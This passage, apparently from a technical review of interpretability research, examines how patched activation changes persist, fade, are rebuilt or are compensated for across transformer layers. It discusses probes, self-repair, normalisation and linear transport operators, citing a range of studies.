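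The directions change less after such a range. The average cosine between the directions at the range's last layer and the next layer was 0.828, counting only cases where the model had a next layer. Henry first gives a higher average, 0.906, but it includes many cases that compare the final layer with itself.

Henry estimated the direction at each layer separately and took the absolute value of each cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no turn. The results show how far the reading direction turns, but not what happens to a patched change as it passes through the layers. If the layers turn that change by the same amount, persistence doesn't fall. In the two-dimensional example, if J rotated every state by the same 53 degrees as the probe, a patch along (1, 0) would become (0.6, 0.8) and have a persistence of 1.

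Some of the turning seems to be common to many concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined how four language models represent mathematical concepts and found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's directions in adjacent layers. Made-up concepts, used as a control, gave the same values. One linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the directions of the rest better than assuming they stayed the same. Four layers apart, the map's predictions had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual directions, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map.

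This map describes how average states at two layers correspond, but the layers between them may transform a patched change differently. A researcher can estimate that transformation by computing the Jacobian, J. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) averages the Jacobian from each layer to the last layer over a thousand prompts, because models represent the same content differently at different layers. To measure persistence, the researcher would instead need the Jacobian from L to T, and could then compare J d with the direction that the probe at T reads.

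### When the original information is still available

A patch can also fade because the rest of the input still contains the old value. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied language models that begin with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. At each layer, a probe (a small nonlinear network) could estimate how much of the text the model had already filled in. At layer 6 of one model, LLaDA, Rulli and colleagues shifted this signal at every token by subtracting the average state for the current stage and adding the average for another stage.

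After the shift, the probes' readings drifted back towards their original values and almost reached them in the last layers, except when the target was an extreme stage such as a finished text. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the model recomputes its progress several times. This is plausible because the masked tokens remain in the input, so later layers can still use them to estimate progress.

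The size of the drift is hard to compare with Sanghavi's numbers. Rulli and colleagues report the difference between the readings with and without the shift, and don't divide it by the effect of replacing the whole layer. The probes also became less accurate in the last layers. A less accurate probe tends to predict values closer to the average, which would shrink the difference even if the state had kept all the change.

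Even a whole-state patch can fade if it leaves out some positions. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, a passage and a table that assigns a symbol to each of several languages, and asked it to name the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the whole residual stream at the last few tokens with its value from a run on a passage in another language, then measured how visible that language was at a fixed set of later layers.

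After a patch at layer 33, the other language no longer showed up in the reading (an effect of 0.005, with an interval that includes zero). After a patch at layer 36, about half of the effect remained (0.045), and from layer 39 on it levelled off near 0.089. The passage was still in the original language, so later layers could read the language from it again. Mazaheri favours this explanation but lists three others: later layers may overwrite the patched value, normalisation may weaken it, or it may not fit the rest of the state. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further interventions, such as hiding the passage after the patch.

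### A persistent reading and an effect on the output

High persistence shows that a later probe can detect the change, but not that the model uses it. Sanghavi acknowledges this limit for the ablation, which shows that the direction matters to the probe but not that the model uses depth to classify images. The patching experiment has the same limit because it also measures a probe's output. To test whether the model uses depth, Sanghavi would have had to measure the effect on the classification.

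Mazaheri measured a patch's effects on the internal reading and on the answer in the same runs. Patching each of three parts of the model at layer 39 moved the internal reading by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83. But patching the residual stream raised the intended answer's score relative to the wrong alternatives by 2.56, while patching the other two parts raised it by only 0.44 and 0.35.

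Conversely, an early intervention can still affect the model's output when a probe at a later layer barely detects it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of steering, trained a separate steering vector for each layer to improve a model's reasoning, and steering at different layers improved performance by similar amounts. Although an early vector improved the model's answers, the change it caused was nearly perpendicular, a few layers later, to the vectors trained for those layers. A probe along one of those later vectors would have detected almost nothing.

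### Counting the features that respond

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) also found that effects weaken with distance, but reached the opposite conclusion from Sanghavi's. Kendiukhov studied a very different kind of model, Geneformer, which is an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. A sparse autoencoder at each layer described the state with 4,608 features, many of which correspond to biological processes such as DNA repair.

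Kendiukhov set one feature at a time to zero in 200 cells and recorded how every feature in the later layers changed. A later feature counted as linked to the ablated one if its average change exceeded half a standard deviation and it changed in the same direction in more than 70% of the cells. The table gives the average number of links per ablated feature, for 30 features at each layer.

| Ablated layer | Links in the next layer or layers | Links in layer 17, the last |
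|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 to 215 in each of layers 1 to 5 | 58 |
| 5 | 191 | 62 |
| 11 | 223 | 145 |
| 15 | 279 | 336 |

For features at layer 0, the number of links falls by almost three quarters before the last layer. But Kendiukhov emphasises that 58 features still respond after 17 layers, and concludes that the model carries early information forward and transforms it rather than deriving it again at each layer.

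The number of links and Sanghavi's persistence can behave very differently when the same change passes through a network.

| What happens to the change by layer T | Persistence along the probe's direction | Number of linked features |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its direction but shrinks to half its size | Falls to 0.5 | Stays the same if the features still pass the threshold |
| It keeps its size but moves to features the probe doesn't read | Falls to 0 | Can stay the same |
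| It spreads thinly but consistently over more features | Depends on what the probe reads | Rises |

Kendiukhov counts a link when the average change in a feature, divided by a standard deviation, passes a threshold. If this is the standard deviation of the changes, as the procedure suggests, a change that shrinks tenfold in every cell keeps the same score. The number of links would then depend on how consistently the features respond rather than how strongly.

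A later feature can also depend on an earlier one without carrying the same information. For example, ablating a DNA-repair feature at layer 0 strongly reduced a feature at layer 6 for the kinetochore, a structure that helps separate chromosomes when a cell divides. Links between features for the same process are closer to persistence in Sanghavi's sense. When Kendiukhov ablated a feature for DNA metabolism at layer 5, features for the same process fell by 1.64 standard deviations at layer 6 and 1.77 at layer 10.

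Even these links don't rule out that the model partly re-derives the information. If later layers restored some of what the ablation removed, fewer features would remain affected, which is consistent with the drop from about 200 links to 58. Sanghavi's fading readings also fit a model that passes depth along in directions that the later probes don't read. A network can both pass information along and re-derive it, since a layer may transform the signal it receives and add to it from other parts of the state.

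## How to tell carried information from recomputed information

A patched change can fade from a later reading because the network rebuilt the old value, erased the new one or compensated for it. It can also fade because the reading direction turned or the rest of the stream grew. Several of these causes can give the same persistence ratio, but a researcher can separate them by looking at the terms of the ratio and by patching or freezing other parts of the network.

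### What passes through and what later blocks add

The state at a position is a running sum. The change that remains at a later layer T is therefore the patch itself plus whatever the patch changed in the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs in between. With d, Δ_L and w_T as before, this gives

shift in the reading at T = (w_T · d)(d · Δ_L) + sum over later blocks of w_T · (output in the patched run − output in the base run)

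The equation is exact even when the blocks are nonlinear. The first term is what the skip connections pass on, and the sum is the response of the later blocks. The table applies the equation to five cases. Two are the small networks from the discussion of persistence, one with a turned reading direction and one that rebuilds its signal. In the other three, the runs differ at layer L only along d.

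| What happens between L and T | Passed on | Added by later blocks | Shift | Difference between unpatched runs | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading direction turns | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.43 |
| A layer rebuilds the value from another direction | 1.00 | −0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Later layers add more of the same signal from other tokens | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
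| A layer erases 57% of the value | 1.00 | −0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| One block erases the value and the next writes it back | 1.00 | −1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Erasure alone leaves persistence at 1, because the layer erases the same share of the signal in the source run as in the patched run. The shift and the difference between the unpatched runs are therefore worth reporting along with their ratio.

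Filling in such a table requires only the stored outputs of every block, with no extra runs. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses a similar projection to measure how far the attention and MLP parts of each layer's update each move the state along a chosen direction. In a single run, this shows what the blocks write. Subtracting the base run from the patched run shows what they write in response to the patch.

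To help find which blocks start the response, the researcher repeats the patch while freezing all later attention outputs, or all later MLP outputs, at their base-run values. If the response disappears in both cases, one kind of block probably acts through the other. Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention weights instead. Freezing outputs is stricter, because a head with frozen weights still copies the patched value from any position it attends to.

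### Rebuilding from other directions and tokens

The counterpart of a single-direction patch replaces everything in the layer except that direction. At the patched position, the new state is

h' = h_source − d (d · Δ_L)

and all other positions take their source values. To first order, the persistence of this patch is 1 minus that of the direction, so it adds little on its own. It becomes useful when the researcher splits it into the other directions at the same position and the other positions. Suppose the direction alone has a persistence of 0.2, the rest of its position 0.1, and the other positions 0.7. Later layers then get most of the value from other tokens. If the three numbers add up to much less than 1, later layers probably respond only when several parts of the state agree. If they add up to much more, any one of several copies may be enough.

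Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, describe a clear case of re-reading. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters and 28 layers that chooses between options. Each option has a marker token, a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score from the state at its marker. In the base run, they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, and a fine-tuned version of Laya often chose by name. They then copied states into the base run from a run with the names correctly placed, and measured how much of its lost lead the correct description regained.

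| States copied from the source run | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers before layer 13 has almost no effect, because information from the misplaced names moves into them again in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the names works only until about layer 15, because by then the markers already contain that information. On two other sets of questions the change was more gradual, and the markers reached 0.70 at layer 16.

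Blocking attention confirmed this explanation. When Khan and colleagues stopped each marker from attending to its own name in layers 14 to 17, the share of answers that followed the misplaced name fell from 67% to 16%, while accuracy on questions with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the same connections in layers 0 to 7 changed the share by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Yet a probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onwards. On its own, this result might suggest that the marker picks up the name at the start and carries it to the end. The experiment covers one model family and synthetic questions, so it doesn't show how common such re-reading is. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues saw a similar shift in TabPFN, where the effect of patching moved from the input column to the predicted column.

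A finer test changes what one position reads from another without changing the other position's own state. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find the digit at place D of a number N written in base B. That digit is N/B^D, rounded down, modulo B. A linear probe at the token for D predicted N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, which suggests that the model computes the quotient there and sends it on.

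Darade and Thorat replaced only the vectors that the answer positions read from this token. When the replacements came from a prompt with a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. When they came from a prompt with a different N or B, no answer changed. The answer positions therefore received D, not the quotient, from this token. A search for the connections the model needs suggested that N, B and D reach the answer positions separately and combine there. The probe could also read much of the quotient in untrained networks, so a value the probe can read isn't necessarily a step in the computation.

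### Edited and erased information that returns

*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) gives an early example of an edit that fades. It studies Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues changed the state at the latest move until a probe classified one square as a different colour. Part of the edit disappeared after the next layer ran. They attribute this to later layers still taking in information about the board from unedited states.

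Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from layer 4 to the last. The predicted moves then fitted the edited board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got similar results by simply adding a direction at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), an edit may have to cover several layers because a transformer may read and write the same content at several layers.

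In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve found that copying the whole state at the last token into one layer had almost no effect compared with copying it into that layer and every later one. This doesn't show that later layers undid the single patch. The repeated patch also replaces the final layer's output, and the first token of the answer depends only on that output, so the patch reproduces the source run for that token by construction. The single patch may have had little effect because the information reached the last token only in later layers.

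To learn more from the repetition, the researcher can patch only one direction, stop patching well before the output, and record how far each later layer moves the reading back toward its old value. If also patching the other positions removes these corrections, the old value was coming from those positions.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a related test for models that recover from corrupted text. The test replaces the attention weights of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with equal weights over all tokens up to that point, so these heads can no longer select tokens by content. If later states then recover less, the recovery depended on reading other tokens selectively.

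Information that survives an ablation is easy to mistake for information that later layers recompute. To tell them apart, a researcher can train one new probe directly after the ablation and another several layers later. If both work, other directions already held a copy, as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice. If only the later probe works, the layers in between recomputed the information or put it into a form that a linear probe can read.

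The ablation also has to be strong enough to test anything. Khan and colleagues removed a probe's direction for the correct name from every marker in four layers at a time, and no answers changed. But the edit moved the difference between the options' scores by only 0.11 logits on average, less than removing a random direction did (0.20). The difference had a standard deviation of 18 logits across questions, so they draw no conclusion from the unchanged answers.

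If even a strong ablation has no effect on the output, the network may have rebuilt the property or never used it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the directions for nesting depth from small transformers had little effect on accuracy. The study attributes the behaviour to attention to the most recent open bracket instead. A probe at a later layer can help distinguish a rebuilt property from an unused one, because it shows whether the property came back.

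### Compensation by later components

Later components can offset a change without restoring the original value, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads in the indirect-object task (IOI) are the best-known example. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair for whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, so removing the support for that token also reduces the suppression. Rushing and Nanda later concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

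Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating component already opposes the signal in the normal run, rather than switching on after an ablation. In their account, weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like help.

To test this, they used pairs of true and false statements that four language models had to judge. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. For a later component r, they fitted the straight line

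contribution of r to the verdict = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative γ counteracts the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5. The contribution is then 0 in the normal run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 after a full swap. To a researcher, the component would seem to become active only when the signal disappears, although its response to the signal never changed.

Of 81 later directions that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu chose the 81 directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other components. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switches on only below some threshold would fit a straight line less well.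 In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

A counterweight that depends only on the patched direction doesn't lower persistence, because it weakens the signal in the source run too. It reduces the shift and the difference between the runs by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. To lower persistence, a component has to respond to something the source run doesn't contain, such as a conflict between the patched value and the other tokens. Varying the size of the patch and freezing the suspected components can help distinguish such a response from a fixed counterweight.

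Some backup heads respond less directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads responded more with each removal, and the suppression of the predicted token fell almost to zero. But the backup heads hardly responded when the study removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the input of selected later heads, so they must respond partly to changes that reach them through other components.

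*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for unknown compensating components by ranking components by how much their ablation effect grows once the main components are removed. On IOI, this recovers the known backup heads. The paper also shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The example with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 has the same problem, since its contribution to the intact run is exactly zero.

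### Erasure, growth and normalisation

A later block can erase a value by writing against the direction that holds it. The forbidden-word experiment seems to be a natural example. Rana read every layer's state with the model's output matrix, so the reading direction stayed the same across layers. In prompts where the model obeyed the instruction, the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. For prompts that strongly suggest the word, the probability ended at 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

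But the forbidden word's probability can also fall because the logits of other words rise. In these prompts, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by only about 1.2, much less than the last MLP raised it. Much of the late fall may therefore come from competing words. To show that the model erases the word, a researcher would need to find negative writes along the word's own direction.

Growth in the residual stream can also look like erasure of a patched change. In many transformers the stream gets longer from layer to layer, and each block normalises it before using it. A change of length 1 is 10% of a stream of length 10 but only 5% of a stream of length 20, so later blocks respond to it less, and a probe on normalised states would show half the shift. Persistence stays the same if the base, source and patched streams all have the same length, because normalisation then also halves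 the difference between the unpatched runs.

Normalisation can still affect the ratio when the patch changes the length of the stream. We can test for this by repeating the patch while dividing by the base run's length at every normalisation. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their four models.

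Growth matters more when a study measures only the angle between states. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) added typos and similar errors to prompts and compared the resulting states with those for the clean text, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, 21% to 60% of the initial difference had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, only 0% to 5% had disappeared, except when the errors were words that sound alike. The differences in these three models generally grew with depth.

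The score could have decreased in the first two models without anything removing the error. For example, the states (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) score 0.40. If later layers add (3, 0) to both, the score falls to 0.03, although the states are as far apart as before. Reporting the length of the difference alongside the angle would settle whether the error was removed. Growth of the part the states share cannot explain the results in the other three models, where the angle widened.

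The remaining difference is also a poor guide to where the error does harm. In the two models with the most reliable patching results, restoring the clean state tended to help least at the layers where the states differed most (rank correlations of −0.72 to −0.88). Labiosa and colleagues caution that each correlation rests on only about three to five independent points, because neighbouring layers are so similar.

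### A turning code and linear transport

To rule out effects from a probe whose direction changes between layers, a researcher can read every later layer along the patched direction d. The skip connections pass on the full change, so any shortfall in the shift along d comes from later blocks. The researcher can then compare this shift with the shift in each layer's own probe. If the shift along d stays full while the probe's shift fades, the probe now reads other directions. If the shift along d fades while the probe's shift holds, later blocks have moved the signal to a new direction.

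Another approach is to learn how the whole code changes between layers. In *Activation Transport Operators* (August 2025), Szablewski and Masiak fitted linear maps that predict a token's state at one layer from its state k layers earlier. They checked the predictions along the directions of sparse-autoencoder features in the later layer. If a feature's R² is close to 1, they count it as linearly transported. If it is low, they conclude that nonlinear computation in between produced the feature. Rotation of the code between layers does not lower R², because a linear map can include the rotation.

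Many features had an R² above 0.95 over short gaps, but fewer did over longer ones. Transport was also weaker in later layers. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers still have room for new features, while later ones delete old information to make space. For features at layer 21, however, transport was weakest over a gap of ten layers and improved again over longer gaps.

They also estimated how many dimensions take part in linear transport to layer 10.

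| Gap | Transported dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2,198 |
| 7 layers | 1,453 |
| 10 layers | 1,291 |

The estimate uses the canonical correlations ρ between two layers, which describe how well a linear map can predict each independent part of the later state:

transported dimensions = (Σρ²)² / Σρ⁴

The formula measures how widely the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If a hundred correlations are equal and the rest are zero, it gives 100 dimensions whether those hundred are 1 or 0.1. The fall from 2,198 to 1,291 therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the information survived.

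To check the maps, Szablewski and Masiak replaced the later states at five of 256 positions with the states the maps predicted. For gaps of less than five layers, this damaged the model's predictions less than 1.2% as much as setting those states to zero did. For a gap of ten layers, the figure was 7.1%. The maps thus preserve most of what the rest of the model uses.

The study covers one model and only transport within a token, so it leaves out what attention brings from other tokens. It also counts a new linear combination of old features as transport. The maps rely on correlations between layers in ordinary runs. If every layer recomputed a passage's language from the surrounding words, the earlier state would still predict the later one well, even if nothing had passed between them. Patching the earlier state and measuring how much of the predicted change appears in the later one would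 test whether the information was carried.

A feature that appears in many layers could likewise be carried forward or recomputed. Szablewski and Masiak cite work by Lawson and colleagues, who trained a single sparse autoencoder on the states of several layers and found some evidence for both. A shared feature shows that two layers represent information in the same way, but either process could produce it. Layers can also carry a value forward and improve it. In Othello-GPT, the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes for the board rose from 90.9% to 99.6% over the first seven states they tested.

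### High persistence through rewriting

Persistence can be high even if the skip connections didn't carry the value, because a layer may read the patched value, replace it and write the same value back, as in the last case of the first table. In the tool-calling agent that Sun and Kazakov studied, the patch changed a reading at a later token. Skip connections alone couldn't have caused this, because they stay within one position, so attention must have copied the signal to the later token.

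Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a case in which a patched value persists because the model keeps computing new states from it. They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. At one written state, they changed a hidden bit in the model's activations but left the text as it was. The model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% and 91% of cases on two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the model wrote the sequence itself on the second version, about 86% of the next three states also followed from the edit.

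Their test for a steering vector is to add it at one layer and subtract the same vector at a later one. The effect should survive the subtraction if the layers in between have written the information elsewhere, and disappear if it still depends on the original vector. In all fourteen cases across two models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. They had added the vectors many layers earlier, so the effect depended on the original vector for much of the network's depth. However, these vectors were far longer than natural changes in activations, and a patch of normal size might behave differently.

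The same idea works for a single receiving layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of removing what an earlier layer wrote. One removes it from the stream, so that every later layer computes without it. The other subtracts it only from the input of one later layer. If that layer's output changes after the first removal but not after the second, the layer depends on what the layers in between computed from the earlier layer's contribution, not directly on the contribution itself.
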